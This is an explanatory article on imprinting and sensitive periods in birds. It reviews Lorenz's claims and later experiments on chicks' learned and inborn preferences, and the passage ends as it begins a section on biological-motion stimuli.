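# Imprinting and sensitive periods: how inborn timing and inborn preferences shape what animals come to value

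## What is imprinting, and what did Lorenz claim about it?

Imprinting is early learning in which a young animal comes to direct its social behaviour at something it meets within a limited time after hatching or birth. In the standard example, a greylag gosling that hatches in an incubator and sees a person before it sees a goose will run after the person as other goslings run after their mother. Biologists have studied imprinting mainly in geese, ducks and domestic chickens, and for about ninety years they have argued about how quickly it happens, how long it lasts, and how much of the outcome is inborn.

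The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz gave the process its name. In *The Companion in the Bird's World*, a 1937 English summary of his work, he described a greylag gosling that he had kept away from other geese for over a week, until he was sure that it followed people. He then gave it to a turkey hen. The gosling soon used the hen for warmth instead of an electric heater, and for a fortnight it followed her as long as Lorenz was out of sight. Whenever he walked past, it left her and followed him. He allowed this only three times, for about a minute each, to avoid training the bird by accident. Once the gosling needed less warming, it abandoned the turkey and hung around the front door, waiting for a person to come out.

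Nothing in a goose egg specifies a human being, so the gosling must have learned whom to follow. But it did not learn equally from all its experiences, since two weeks with a warm turkey affected it less than the week before. The bird may learn whom to follow only at a certain age, and it may also take to some objects more readily than others, whatever its age. In much of the later work on imprinting, researchers have tried to separate these two influences and find out how far later experience can change the result.

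### From Spalding to Lorenz

Douglas Spalding had noticed this before Lorenz. *Instinct, with Original Observations on Young Animals* (Spalding, 1902), a reprint of an 1873 magazine article, reported on more than fifty chickens. To find out whether chicks perceive distance and direction by instinct or have to learn to, Spalding put small hoods over their heads as they hatched, before they had opened their eyes, and left the hoods on for one to three days. He also found that chicks follow any moving object as soon as they can walk. Going by sight alone, they were as ready to follow a duck or a man as a hen. Onlookers who saw chicks running after him thought he had some occult power over them, but he had only let them follow him from the start.

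The chicks were more selective about sounds. Nine of them had spent their first day or two in a dark flannel bag and had never seen or heard a hen. When a hen called from inside a box nine or ten feet away, they set off straight towards the sound.

Spalding also noticed that timing seemed to matter. He kept three chicks hooded until they were nearly four days old, longer than the rest, and when he took the hoods off they fled from him and beat against the window. He believed they would have run to him if he had unhooded them a day earlier, and he attributed the change to something inside the birds rather than to experience, though he had only three chicks to go on. Another chick, ten days old, would not go back to its mother although she followed it and tried to entice it. It ran to the house or to any person it saw, even though Spalding drove it back with a small branch dozens of times.

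The Berlin zoologist Oskar Heinroth studied the subject in waterfowl. Nice (1953), in *Some Experiences in Imprinting Ducklings*, repeats Heinroth's 1911 statement that a newly hatched grey goose adopts the first living being it sees as its parent, whereas ducklings from an incubator flee when they first see a man. Lorenz later emphasized this difference.

He did so in a 209-page paper, which the *Journal für Ornithologie* printed in two parts in July and October 1935. Birkhead and Schulze-Hagen (2023), in *A new foundation for the study of bird behaviour*, reconstruct its origins from Lorenz's letters. They credit him with extraordinary originality, but also describe him as a master at taking over other people's ideas, including Heinroth's. The title word, *Kumpan*, came from the physiologist Jakob von Uexküll and means a companion for one activity only, such as hunting or drinking. Lorenz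 thought that a bird often perceives another bird as separate things to follow, court and feed, and need not grasp that they are the same animal. For example, his tame jackdaw kept company with hooded crows, courted human beings and cared for a young jackdaw. He called the process that normally directs all these reactions to the bird's own species *Prägung*, which he translated as "imprinting".

### The terms

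Lorenz used one word for what later researchers regard as two processes, filial and sexual imprinting. Bolhuis (1991), in *Mechanisms of Avian Imprinting*, defines filial imprinting as the process through which a young animal's social behaviour becomes limited to a particular object or class of objects. By this definition, a chick that follows an object more and more vigorously has imprinted only if it also prefers that object to unfamiliar ones. Sexual imprinting is the effect of early social experience on which kind of partner the animal courts as an adult. It takes place later in development than filial imprinting, and the two may overlap only in part.

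Most experiments use precocial birds, which can see and walk soon after hatching, because a songbird nestling is blind and immobile at first and cannot show what it would follow. Researchers usually hatch chicks or ducklings in the dark so that they are naive, meaning they have no experience of the test objects. At about a day old, the birds are exposed to a moving or flashing object, commonly for an hour or two. Given this long exposure, Bateson (2017), in *Imprinting and Attachment*, finds the word "imprinting" misleading because it suggests a single stamp. A chick has to learn what its mother looks like from the front, back and side, near and far, and it cannot work out one view from another.

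A predisposition is a preference that appears without any experience of the preferred thing, although it may need other experience to develop. The chicks that ran to a hen's call they had never heard had a predisposition for that sound. A template is an inborn, usually rough specification of what the animal should learn about or attach itself to.

People who write about imprinting often blur the distinction between a critical period and a sensitive period. Patrick Bateson and Robert Hinde, in a passage that Bolhuis quotes, took "critical period" to imply a sharply bounded phase with no susceptibility before or after it, so that the same experience at another age would leave no lasting trace. A sensitive period is only a stage when a given experience has a stronger effect than at other stages. The stricter idea is much easier to refute, because one well-controlled case of lasting attachment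 formed outside the supposed limits would be enough. Any number of such cases would be consistent with a sensitive period, as long as the effect was weaker outside it.

### Four claims

What Lorenz said about imprinting comes down to four statements that an experimenter can test.

1. Imprinting needs no reward. The young bird becomes attached without getting food, warmth or any other benefit from the object.
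2. It happens only in a brief period. The same exposure at another age produces no attachment.
3. Nothing can undo it. Later experience with a second object does not displace the first.
4. It fixes adult mate choice. The kind of animal that the chick treats as its parent is the kind it will court when mature.

Lorenz worded and grouped these points slightly differently. His list, which he wrote to separate imprinting from associative learning (learning by linking one event with another), begins with the brief period and irreversibility. He adds that the bird acquires the object of a behaviour long before it can perform the behaviour, and that its experience with a parent determines what it will later court. His remark that success in carrying out an action is irrelevant to acquiring its object appears only in the passage leading up to the list.

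Lorenz's evidence consists of stories about individual birds, many of them very good. On reward, he cites a male South American bittern that A. F. J. Portielje had raised at the Amsterdam Zoo. The bird courted people. It refused a female at first, but accepted her after a long time alone together and raised several broods with her. Yet whenever Portielje appeared, the male drove the female off the nest and invited him to incubate the eggs. The bittern had bred successfully only with the female, but it still preferred the man. This shows that an animal can want a partner without ever having completed a sexual act with that partner, but it doesn't rule out any role for reward, because somebody, presumably Portielje, had fed the young bittern. The gosling and the turkey provide better evidence, because the source of warmth was not preferred there.

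Lorenz uses the partridge as his example of the brief period for imprinting. Within a few hours, its chicks fix on the object they will follow. This process begins as they dry off and ends before they can stand. He gives no counts and no comparison with chicks that met their parents later.

Lorenz was most emphatic that imprinting is permanent, calling it "totally irreversible". This could mean that the bird will never accept anything but its first object, or that it will always prefer that object when it has the choice. The first reading is false, because Lorenz's own bittern mated with a female of its own species and raised young with her. The second reading fits both the bittern and the gosling.

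Part of Lorenz's confidence came from embryology. Hans Spemann and his school had moved cells from one part of a frog embryo to another. Cells moved early enough developed to suit their new position, while cells moved after a certain stage kept developing as if they were still in the old one, producing a malformed animal. Lorenz saw the same narrow period and irreversibility in imprinting, and concluded that instinctive reactions develop more like organs than like products of higher mental processes. He admitted that how much weight to give the parallel was a matter of personal opinion, and the analogy cannot show whether imprinting in geese is reversible.

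The fourth claim depends heavily on evidence from one Muscovy drake. A pair of greylag geese had hatched a clutch of Muscovy duck eggs for Lorenz. The family broke up early, and from their seventh week the young ducks ignored geese and behaved normally with other Muscovies. Ten months later the only male among them began to pursue greylags of both sexes and tried to mate with them.

Other people repeated these claims with fewer qualifications than the observations warranted. Bolhuis cites the psychologist Eckhard Hess, who tested ducklings at different ages in the 1950s, as one of those who joined Lorenz in treating imprinting as distinct from other learning. When Lorenz shared the Nobel Prize in 1973, the Karolinska Institute still wrote of a "critical period" and "irreversible" behaviour patterns, in a text quoted by Birkhead and Schulze-Hagen. It added that a newborn duckling will follow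 the first moving object it sees, whether that is its mother, a cardboard box or a balloon. Laboratory workers have got ducklings to follow all sorts of objects, but Heinroth's ducklings had run away from people.

In 1937 Lorenz described imprinting as a process that occurs only in birds, but he later extended his work on it to human beings, as Vicedo shows in *The Father of Ethology and the Foster Mother of Ducks*. Vicedo connects Lorenz's popularity in the United States with the worry about mothers and infants after the Second World War.

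### The curlew and the greylag

Lorenz thought imprinting varied even among birds. Greylag goslings readily followed their keeper, but curlew chicks that hatched in an incubator and had never seen any other living creature could not be made to follow him and only tried to escape.

Lorenz explained the contrast by what he called innate perceptory patterns, which correspond closely to templates. He compared such a pattern to a lock and the stimuli that set off a reaction to its key. A tick's pattern is simple, and the animal will try to bite anything that smells of butyric acid and has a temperature of about 37 degrees. He supposed that a young curlew's pattern for a parent is so detailed that only a curlew fits it, which leaves experience almost nothing to add. The greylag's pattern has very little detail. A newly hatched gosling looks upward, greets almost any sound or movement, and follows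 the source if it moves away. Lorenz had credible reports of goslings following boats.

Mallards come in between. Lorenz at first believed that their ducklings would not accept a human foster parent. They also ran away from a Muscovy duck that had hatched them, yet they accepted white domestic ducks, which look less like a wild mallard hen than the Muscovy did. The domestic duck resembles the mallard mainly in its call and general manner. So Lorenz took seven mallard ducklings that were drying under a heater and quacked at them. When they could walk, they followed him as closely as they would have followed their mother, and if he stopped quacking for long, they began to peep as lost ducklings do. They accepted him without the quacking only much later.

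According to Bolhuis, the curlew has an inborn schema of its companion, while the greylag forms one by experience. Lorenz himself treated the difference more as a matter of degree, with imprinting filling in whatever the inborn schema leaves open. He compared this to a medieval artist drawing a figure around a constellation, who has a free hand where the stars are few and very little freedom where they are many. The amount of inborn detail could also vary between reactions within a species. Lorenz's greylags followed him when he walked and when he swam in the Danube, but once in the air they ignored him and flew after other geese, because following in flight depends on a pale grey and black wing pattern that humans lack.

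Lorenz wrote that a gosling's precise timing partly makes up for its imprecise inborn template of a parent's form. In the wild, whatever moves and calls beside a gosling just after it hatches is almost certainly a parent, so an animal that learns at the right moment needs to know very little about its parent in advance. This is probably the paper's most useful point for the question of inborn values. If he is right, a bird should depend heavily on timing when its template is loose and hardly at all when it is specific.

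### What it means for an animal to value something

In behavioural terms, we can say that an animal values an object when it chooses that object over others, works to reach it, and shows distress when it is gone.

Researchers usually measure imprinting by letting a chick choose between the familiar object and a strange one. The preference score is the percentage of the chick's total approach effort that it directs at the familiar object, so 50 means no preference. Following alone is a poor guide to preference. The gosling that followed a turkey for two weeks showed which companion mattered more to it only when it had to choose between the turkey and Lorenz.

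Bateson reports that chicks and mallard ducklings straight from a dark incubator, which had not yet imprinted on anything, quickly learn to press a pedal that turns on a flashing, rotating light. Young birds will evidently work to see a conspicuous object before they are attached to it. This complicates the claim that imprinting needs no reward, since seeing the object may itself be rewarding. Distress calls also need careful interpretation, because a naive duckling alone in a lit alley gives shrill peeps and stops when almost any conspicuous object comes into view. The evidence of attachment is that a trained bird calls less beside the familiar object than beside a new one.

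None of this shows that a bird has values in the human sense, which is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom means when he asks how people acquire their values. People can give reasons for what they value, apply their values to new cases, and disown a liking they wish they did not have. A smoker chooses cigarettes, goes out in the rain for them and is miserable without them, but may still think them worthless. The three signs cannot distinguish a craving from a conviction in a person or a duckling.

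Lorenz warned that a bird may direct a whole series of actions at one companion without understanding their purpose, or even recognizing that it is dealing with the same individual throughout. He had watched mallard hens with newly hatched broods. A hen that heard the distress call of a Muscovy duckling would rush to defend it from a human hand as she would her own young, because the calls of the two species are nearly alike. When the rescued duckling then tried to join her brood, she attacked it and sometimes killed it, because its down had the wrong pattern.

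## How does a chick come to prefer an object it has merely seen?

Lorenz's gosling had spent over a week among people before it met the turkey, so nobody can say which hours of that week shaped its preference. Later researchers controlled everything a young bird sees. In the standard experiment, they move a day-old chick from a dark incubator to a running wheel facing a rotating red box or blue cylinder, lit from inside. The wheel turns under the chick's feet, so it can run towards the object for an hour or two without getting closer. The object gives it neither food nor warmth. The chick then goes back into the dark. Some hours later, often the next day, the experimenter gives it a choice between the two objects and records how far it runs towards each.

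The preference score summarizes the choice:

preference score = 100 × (approach to the familiar object) ÷ (approach to both objects together)

Suppose a chick trained with the red box runs 24 metres towards the box and 6 metres towards the cylinder. Its score is 100 × 24 ÷ 30, or 80. A chick that ran only 2.4 metres and 0.6 metres would also score 80, because the score measures how one-sided the choice was, not how hard the chick tried. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026), a review largely of McCabe's own group's work, notes that a chick that approaches neither object scores 50, the same as a chick that likes both equally.

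A high score is evidence of learning only if the chick didn't like that object better to begin with. In an experiment that Bolhuis reviews, untrained chicks slightly preferred a red light to a yellow one, and chicks trained with red ended up with a stronger preference than chicks trained with yellow. Experimenters therefore try to use two objects that are about equally attractive, and train half the birds with each. The red box and blue cylinder were designed as such a pair. Pictures on a monitor also trigger imprinting, according to *Steps towards a computational ethology* (Zanon, Lemaire and Vallortigara, 2021).

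### Fifteen minutes or an hour

With the box and the cylinder, 15 minutes of training produces a preference that lasts at least two days. An hour of training gives about the same score. The chick may learn nothing more after the first 15 minutes, or it may learn more without raising its score.

McCabe's group ran an experiment to find out, and apparently first reported it at a congress in 2004. They trained chicks on one object for either 15 or 60 minutes while a loudspeaker played a hen's maternal call, which makes visual imprinting more effective. The next day, half the chicks from each training condition spent 30 minutes with the object they had not seen before, without the call, while the others stayed in the dark. All the chicks then took a silent choice test.

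Among chicks that had stayed in the dark, training time made no difference. Half an hour with the new object significantly lowered the scores of chicks trained for 15 minutes, but did not significantly lower those of chicks trained for an hour. The difference between these two effects was significant (p = 0.016), although the statistics imply only a few dozen birds. The extra 45 minutes of training evidently had an effect that appeared only after chicks saw a rival object. Two animals can therefore show the same preference but differ in how easily they will give it up, which matters when judging whether an attachment is permanent.

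Longer exposure also lets a chick make finer distinctions than telling a red box from a blue cylinder. After four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed jungle fowl, chicks preferred it to another with similar plumage.

The chick's memory continues to change after the object has gone. In one experiment described in McCabe's review, every chick had two one-hour sessions with the red box. Some then rested undisturbed in the dark from the fifth to the eleventh hour after training began. For the others, the wheel turned slowly for one minute in every half-hour during that period, which prevented sustained sleep, and they rested in the following six hours. The next day, the chicks that rested first had a mean score of about 85. Those that rested later had a mean score of about 56, which was not reliably different from no preference.

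### A passing preference for novelty

Fifteen minutes of exposure can also lead chicks to prefer a new colour to the one they have seen. Jackson and Bateson showed day-old chicks a flashing light, red for some and yellow for others, for 15, 30 or 60 minutes. Soon afterwards, each chick could press a pedal to choose which colour it saw. McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, reports that chicks exposed for 15 minutes chose the new colour. This preference was weaker after 30 minutes of exposure, and after 60 minutes the chicks chose the familiar colour. Bateson and Jaeckel found similar results when they measured approach instead of pedal presses.

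Bateson explained this with a mathematical model in which three things change as the chick looks at an object. The object becomes steadily more attractive, and so does anything that looks slightly different from it. The chick also gets better at noticing differences, so the range of things that look only slightly different shrinks. At first the chick prefers the familiar object, then for a while it prefers slightly different ones. Eventually it discriminates so well that nothing counts as slightly different, and its preference for the familiar object grows without competition.

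The model also predicts that the more alike two test objects are, the later the preference for the new one will appear. This might explain why chicks preferred the familiar object after 15 minutes with the box or cylinder. Those two objects differed in both shape and colour, while the lights differed only in colour, so the novelty phase may already have ended for the chicks trained with the box or cylinder. But the hen's call could also explain the faster learning in some of these experiments. Nobody has tested the prediction rigorously, because it is hard to make a series of objects that differ by suitable amounts.

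A preference for slight novelty would be useful to a chick with a real mother. Once the chick knows her front view, it finds her side view a little strange and therefore attractive, so it moves round to look and learns that view too. Bateson argues that this makes attachment much more flexible than if the chick preferred only the first thing it saw.

The chick also has to treat all these views as one animal. In one experiment, chicks saw two views of a model jungle fowl hen alternate either rapidly or slowly. They then had to learn to approach only one view, for which they got gentle heat. The chicks that had seen the views alternate rapidly learned this more slowly, as if they had come to treat the two views as the same object. Chantrey had earlier found the same effect with artificial objects. Chicks had trouble telling two objects apart if they had appeared within 30 seconds of each other,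 but not if the gap was over five minutes. According to Bolhuis, a later team could repeat Chantrey's result only by copying the conditions exactly, so the effect may be fragile.

Gradual change seems to further widen the range of objects a chick treats as familiar. Ryan and Lea kept chicks with a string of four table-tennis balls, all white or all brown, and every four days replaced one ball with one of the other colour. Once the whole string had changed colour, these chicks had no significant preference for either version. Chicks whose string changed all at once on day 17 still preferred the old colour on average. The comparison is imperfect because the first group met the new colour earlier and saw more of it. Still, it suggests that a chick can stay attached to something that changes slowly, such as a sibling growing feathers.

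A chick or duckling can learn to prefer a relation between objects, such as sameness or difference, even when the objects themselves are new. Martinho and Kacelnik exposed ducklings to a moving pair of objects that were either the same shape or different shapes. When the ducklings were then given two new pairs, they preferred the one with the familiar relation. The result was similar when the objects matched or differed in colour.

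### Does the chick need a reward?

Lorenz's claim that imprinting needs no reward is correct if "reward" means food, warmth or contact, because chicks in the running wheel get none of these from the box and prefer it anyway. But perhaps the sight of the box is itself an unusual kind of reward, and the chick becomes attached to the box through ordinary conditioning.

Howard Hoffman and his colleagues developed this second idea into a theory, with movement as the reward. In classical conditioning, a dog that salivates at food without training comes to salivate at a neutral signal, such as a bell, that accompanies the food. In Hoffman's theory, movement corresponds to the food, and the object's colour and shape correspond to the bell. A moving object comforts a naive duckling from the start, and after the duckling has watched it for some time, the colour and shape alone have the same effect.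 Hoffman also proposed that a fear of new things grows with age, whether or not the bird has imprinted, and makes later attachments harder to form.

Hoffman and Ratner's ducklings behaved as the theory predicts. At first they gave distress calls when the object stood still and were quiet when it moved. After they had spent time with the moving object, they were quiet beside it even when it was still.

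Aoki, Mori and colleagues (2022), in *Imprintability of Newly Hatched Domestic Chicks on an Artificial Object*, followed the same change minute by minute. They placed chicks on a running disc in front of a monitor. A yellow object appeared, stood still for four seconds, turned back and forth with sounds for six, and stood still for two more before it vanished. The chicks saw this 180 times in an hour and, after an hour's break, another 180 times. At first, 30-hour-old chicks ran mainly when the object moved and made sounds, but in the second session they ran more when it was still. An hour later they preferred the silent, motionless yellow object to a blue one. The 24-hour-old chicks ran about as much during training but had lower preference scores afterwards, so here too approach during training was a poor guide to later preference.

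These results do not show that movement was a reward. The chicks may have looked at the object more because it moved, and learned its appearance just by looking. The running-disc experiment had no group that saw only a still object, and the movement always came with sound.

Other evidence counts against the theory. Several experimenters have got chicks to imprint on objects that never moved, so movement cannot be the only source of reward. Bolhuis and two colleagues also checked two predictions of conditioning theory, and the available data supported neither. The first, called latent inhibition, is that a bird that has seen the object standing still many times will later be slower to connect the object's shape with movement. The second is that if a bird has already imprinted, many sessions with the still object will wear the attachment away, just as a dog stops salivating at a bell that no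 longer brings food.

A defender of conditioning can answer that the reward is the whole object rather than its movement. This version is harder to refute because both of those tests depend on separating the object from the reward, which is impossible if the object is itself the reward.

One prediction from conditioning still holds for imprinting. In conditioning, an animal that has learned that one signal predicts a reward learns little about a second signal added later, because the second adds no new information. This is called blocking. De Vos and Bolhuis housed chicks for six days with either two yellow cylinders or two red ones, then housed both groups for seven days with one yellow and one blue cylinder. The chicks first housed with yellow cylinders became less attached to the blue one than those first housed with red.

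Blocking would produce this result, which is the best evidence here for a conditioning account. But a chick attached to a yellow cylinder will probably stay close to it and pay less attention to a blue one, and that alone could explain the result. The chicks from the red cylinders had no familiar companion to stay with. Bolhuis himself says other interpretations need testing.

Two further experiments fit conditioning less well. In many conditioning procedures, a more striking signal reduces learning about a weaker one that appears with it. Yet when jungle-fowl chicks lived with two different objects together, about half became attached to one and half to the other, apparently at random. And chicks trained with a red object learned more about its shape than chicks trained with a yellow object of the same shape, although red is the more attractive colour and, by that rule, should have reduced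 learning about the shape. Van Kampen and De Vos, who ran both experiments, explained the results by attention, proposing that a chick becomes attached to whatever it notices first and learns more about the details of things it finds attractive.

In Bateson's work with Reese, naive chicks learned to press a pedal for the sight of a conspicuous object. This is the most direct evidence on whether such a sight can be a reward, because the chicks could not yet have been attached to what they saw. Bateson adds that a chick's age and earlier experience affect how well it learns the pedal task in the same way as they affect imprinting. He sees the naive chick's restless peeping as a search that ends when it sees a suitable object.

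The sight of a conspicuous object is rewarding to a chick before it has learned anything about that object, and any account of imprinting has to include some such inborn source of reward. The reward need not come from movement, and certainly not from food or warmth. Size, colour and brightness also affect what chicks and ducklings will approach. In one study, ducklings followed objects larger than a matchbox and pecked at smaller ones.

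It is less clear whether this reward makes the chick remember the object. Chicks that controlled the object's appearances by their own actions did not form a stronger preference than partners that saw the same appearances without controlling them. The chick's effort doesn't matter much either, since the amount of running during training is only weakly related to the later preference. However, sights can strengthen learning about sounds. Chicks that heard a hen's clucking for three and a half hours came to prefer it slightly, and the preference was significantly greater when a rotating red box was also present. The box may have rewarded them for listening or only made them more alert.

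Lorenz was right that a chick can form an attachment without a conventional reward. But the chick starts out liking some sights and not others, and learning turns this broad liking into a preference for one object. Later experiments on untrained chicks showed that this initial liking is sometimes much more specific than a taste for bright, moving things.

### Where the memory is

Learning what an object looks like must change something in a chick's brain. In 1979 Horn, McCabe and Bateson looked for this change by giving chicks a radioactive ingredient of RNA, which cells use to make proteins. Chicks that had learned more about the imprinting object had taken up more of the ingredient in one small part of the forebrain, the IMM (intermediate and medial mesopallium). Differences in how much the birds had seen or moved, or in how excited they had been, could not explain this result.

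A correlation of this kind has a weakness. Perhaps quick learners have a more active IMM before training starts. McCabe sets out a statistical check for this. The variance of a brain measurement in trained chicks splits into two parts:

variance in trained chicks = (variance in trained chicks × ρ²) + residual variance

Here ρ is the correlation between the brain measurement and the preference score. Suppose the measurement has a variance of 4 in untrained chicks and the correlation after training is 0.6, so that ρ² is 0.36. If training caused the correlation, it added new variation to the old, so the residual variance is still 4 and the total rises to 6.25. If the correlation only reflects an existing aptitude for learning, training added no variation, so the total is still 4 and the residual falls to 2.56. In the IMM, Fos, a protein that marks recently active nerve cells, fits the first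 pattern and so seems to reflect learning, while some other molecules fit the second and seem to reflect aptitude.

Stronger evidence comes from experiments that interfere with the IMM. When researchers removed it from both sides of the brain before training, chicks did not imprint on artificial objects, with no detectable side effects on behaviour. The removal only weakened their preference for a stuffed jungle fowl. Injecting the IMM with D-AP5, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, also prevented imprinting, with no detectable effect on the chicks' ability to see and move. These receptors respond to the chemical messenger glutamate and help strengthen connections between nerve cells.

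Chicks without an IMM can still learn a task that requires them to tell two visual stimuli apart, so they can see and can still learn some things. This weakens the view that imprinting is ordinary conditioning by reward, since we might then expect chicks that can't imprint to fail at this task too. It doesn't refute that view, because the same kind of learning could take place in two parts of the brain.

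In a third kind of experiment, researchers created a preference by stimulating the brain directly. McCabe, Horn and Bateson gave chicks bursts of electrical pulses through electrodes in the IMM, at either 1.5 or 4.5 bursts a second, for a total of five hours. Each chick then stood in the middle of a two-metre track with a light at each end, one flashing 1.5 times a second and the other 4.5 times. Chicks moved towards the light that flashed at the rate at which they had been stimulated. The same stimulation in two areas that process incoming visual information had no such effect.

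In that experiment, activity in the IMM was enough to change what a chick later approached, even though no flashing light had caused the activity. The stimulation carried only a rhythm, so the result is not evidence that an electrode could make a chick prefer a red box. But the result is hard to explain if the IMM merely passes signals to a memory stored elsewhere.

The chick also stores a memory of the object outside the IMM. If surgeons removed the right IMM soon after training, the chick depended on the left one to recognize the object a day later. If they removed the left one first, the chick still recognized the object after losing the right one as well. By then the right IMM had apparently helped to set up the second memory, whose location is unknown. The memory in the IMM is also unsteady at first. The number of IMM cells that respond to the training object rises, falls, and then rises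 again to about three times its original level a day after training. When researchers disturbed the chicks' early sleep, the second rise did not last.

### Chicks, boxes and real mothers

Most of what we know about filial imprinting comes from a few species in artificial conditions. *A systematic review of methodologies for studying behavioral imprinting* (Chamberlain, Kacelnik and colleagues, 2023) classified 192 experiments from 176 papers. Of these, 132 studied birds. About half of these bird experiments used the order that includes chickens and quail, and 49 used the domestic chicken. Filial imprinting in precocial birds was the subject of 71 experiments, more than all the experiments on animals other than birds. About 86 per cent of the 192 experiments used captive-raised animals in a laboratory.

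Only 17 of the 93 experiments on filial imprinting used live animals as the imprinting object, compared with 72 of the 82 on sexual imprinting. Any apparent difference in how the two processes work may therefore come partly from the methods. The count excludes 202 papers that used only physiological methods, including much of the research on the IMM. The search also missed some relevant work that the reviewers already knew about, such as a study of mother goats and their kids.

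Artificial objects are the right choice for testing whether a chick can become attached without food or warmth, because a live hen supplies both warmth and company. But they are a poor guide to how much warmth and company matter when they are present. Ten Cate found that young Japanese quail formed a stronger preference for a live hen than for a moving stuffed one, and that the preference was stronger the more the hen pecked at the chick or otherwise directed her behaviour at it. The preference was also stronger the more the chick directed its own behaviour at the hen, so it is hard to be certain which bird was influencing the other. The first day with a real mother is also very different from a session in a running wheel. Bateson points out that chicks and ducklings spend most of that day's daylight hours underneath her, keeping warm, and seem to pay her hardly any attention.

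## Does a chick hatch already knowing what to follow?

Chicks seem to have some inborn idea of what a mother looks like, although they will also become attached to a red box or a string of table-tennis balls. Mark Johnson, Johan Bolhuis and Gabriel Horn found at Cambridge in the 1980s that chicks who had never seen a hen came to prefer a stuffed hen to a red box when they were about two days old.

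Many of a naive chick's other preferences are for single features, and Bolhuis calls these general predispositions. Chicks approach red and blue things more readily than yellow and green ones, and they like round objects about 10 to 20 centimetres across. Kovach and his colleagues managed to breed quail for the colours they preferred as naive chicks, so such biases can be partly inherited. General predispositions aren't specific to hens, since a chick that likes red will approach a red box just as readily. A specific predisposition is a preference for a more complex combination of features, such as a head on a neck.

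### A preference that appears on the second day

In their 1985 experiment, Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn divided day-old chicks into three groups. One group saw a rotating stuffed jungle fowl, the wild form of the domestic chicken. Another saw a rotating red box, and the third saw only white light. The chicks chose between the fowl and the box 2 or 24 hours after training.

Training shifted the chicks' preferences towards whatever they had seen. But in all three groups, chicks favoured the fowl more strongly after 24 hours than after 2 hours. This was true even of the chicks trained with the box, which had seen no hen before the test.

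Suppose, to use invented numbers, that after 2 hours the light-only chicks direct 50 per cent of their approach at the fowl, the box-trained chicks 30 per cent and the fowl-trained chicks 70 per cent. A day later the figures are 65, 45 and 85. Training has moved a group 20 points above or below the light-only chicks, and the extra day has raised every group by 15. In the real data, too, all the scores rose while the gaps between the trained and untrained chicks stayed about the same. Learning and the predisposition therefore seem to contribute separately to the chick's choice. Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn (1992), in *Predispositions and learning*, again found that box-trained chicks shifted towards the fowl.

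Chicks don't need to see anything for this preference to develop. In a companion experiment, chicks spent two one-hour periods in running wheels in complete darkness, which could not have taught them what a hen looks like. Two hours later they had no preference between the fowl and the box, but a day later they preferred the fowl. Chicks left undisturbed in a dark incubator did not develop the preference. McCabe writes that the mild stress of being handled and put into a wheel is enough to trigger it, though this seems to work only at a certain age.

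### What counts as a hen?

Johnson and Horn next tried to find out what attracted chicks to the stuffed fowl. In experiments published in 1988, they gave dark-reared chicks a choice between an intact fowl and one of several altered versions. They made some of these by reassembling the wings, head, rump and legs in the wrong places. For the most extreme version, they cut the skin into small pieces and stuck them onto a rotating box, which kept the colours and texture of a hen but had no recognisable body parts.

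At about 52 hours old, chicks preferred the intact fowl to the version without recognizable parts, but they liked a jumbled hen, or a head and neck on a box, as much as a whole bird. They also didn't prefer a stuffed hen to a stuffed gadwall (a kind of duck) or even to a stuffed polecat (a predator).

Johnson and Horn concluded that the head and neck probably attracted the chicks, and that these did not have to be a hen's. But most of their evidence came from chicks showing no preference. A chick that runs equally towards a hen and a polecat may find their heads equally attractive, or it may like each for a different reason. The test may also have been too crude to detect a preference.

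Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara (2019), in *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks*, tested the role of the head more directly. They played rhythmic music to day-old chicks in the dark instead of giving them the earlier session in the wheel. A day later, each chick spent half an hour in a running wheel between two stuffed specimens, the first objects it had ever seen.

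| Choice | Chicks favouring the first specimen | Average share of running towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Intact hen or cut-up hen | 10 of 12 | 63% |
| Intact chick or cut-up chick | 8 of 10 | 60% |
| Duck with wings covered or duck with head covered | 10 of 11 | 66% |
| Polecat with trunk covered or polecat with head covered | 7 of 14 | 50% |

The duck result is the best evidence that the head matters, because the two ducks were well matched in size and in how much of the body was hidden. It also shows that the head can belong to another species. The polecat result is harder to interpret. With only 14 chicks, the true average could plausibly lie between about 43 and 58 per cent, so a weak preference for the visible head is still possible. Rosa-Salva and her colleagues suggest that fear of a predator may have cancelled out the attraction. Their result doesn't strictly contradict the 1988 result,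 because Johnson and Horn never compared polecats with and without a visible head.

These preferences are also weak compared with those that chicks can form by imprinting on a red box, although the training and testing differed too much for an exact comparison.

The chick's inborn target is therefore loosely specified. Lorenz compared such a target to a lock, and the chick's opens for a duck or another chick, and perhaps for a polecat. Naive mallard ducklings seem no more selective, since they showed no preference between a stuffed adult female and stuffed ducklings. Near a real nest, a loose target is usually good enough, because most of the heads a young bird sees belong to its mother and siblings. But the bird still has to learn which hen is its mother.

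### Why "template" can mislead

Such a loose target still counts as a template, but the word can also suggest a filter that lets the chick learn only about hens. Bolhuis, Johnson and Horn tested this second idea. They first let chicks develop the preference for the fowl by putting them in running wheels in the dark, then exposed them to the red box when they were about 50 hours old. The chicks still learned the box's characteristics, so the predisposition had not stopped them from learning about things without heads.

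The predisposition doesn't seem to make hens easier to learn about, either. Bolhuis knew of no report that chicks or ducklings learn faster with stuffed birds than with artificial objects. In some experiments, the young birds needed longer with a stuffed bird to reach a similar preference score. The predisposition influences what a chick approaches, and so what it is likely to learn about, but a chick with only a box to approach will learn about the box.

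Brain lesions can also impair learning without impairing the predisposition. Johnson and Horn found that the predisposition developed normally after they destroyed the IMM on both sides of the brain. This can explain why chicks that could no longer imprint on a box still had some preference for a stuffed fowl.

In another experiment, they trained chicks with one of two stuffed jungle fowl and then let them choose between the two. Chicks with an intact IMM preferred the fowl they had seen, while chicks without one had no significant preference. So a chick without an IMM can be drawn to hens in general but can't recognize a particular one.

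Hormones may also affect learning and the predisposition differently. Bolhuis and two colleagues injected newly hatched chicks with testosterone and later trained them with either a stuffed fowl or the red box. Among chicks trained with the fowl, those given testosterone had higher preference scores than those without it. The injections made no such difference among chicks trained with the box. The researchers took this to mean that testosterone acts on the predisposition rather than on learning itself.

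### Things that move like animals

A stuffed hen on a turntable has a head but does not move like a hen. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, tested chicks with movement alone, using point-light animations that show only a few dots marking an animal's body and limbs. People can tell from the dots what the animal is doing.

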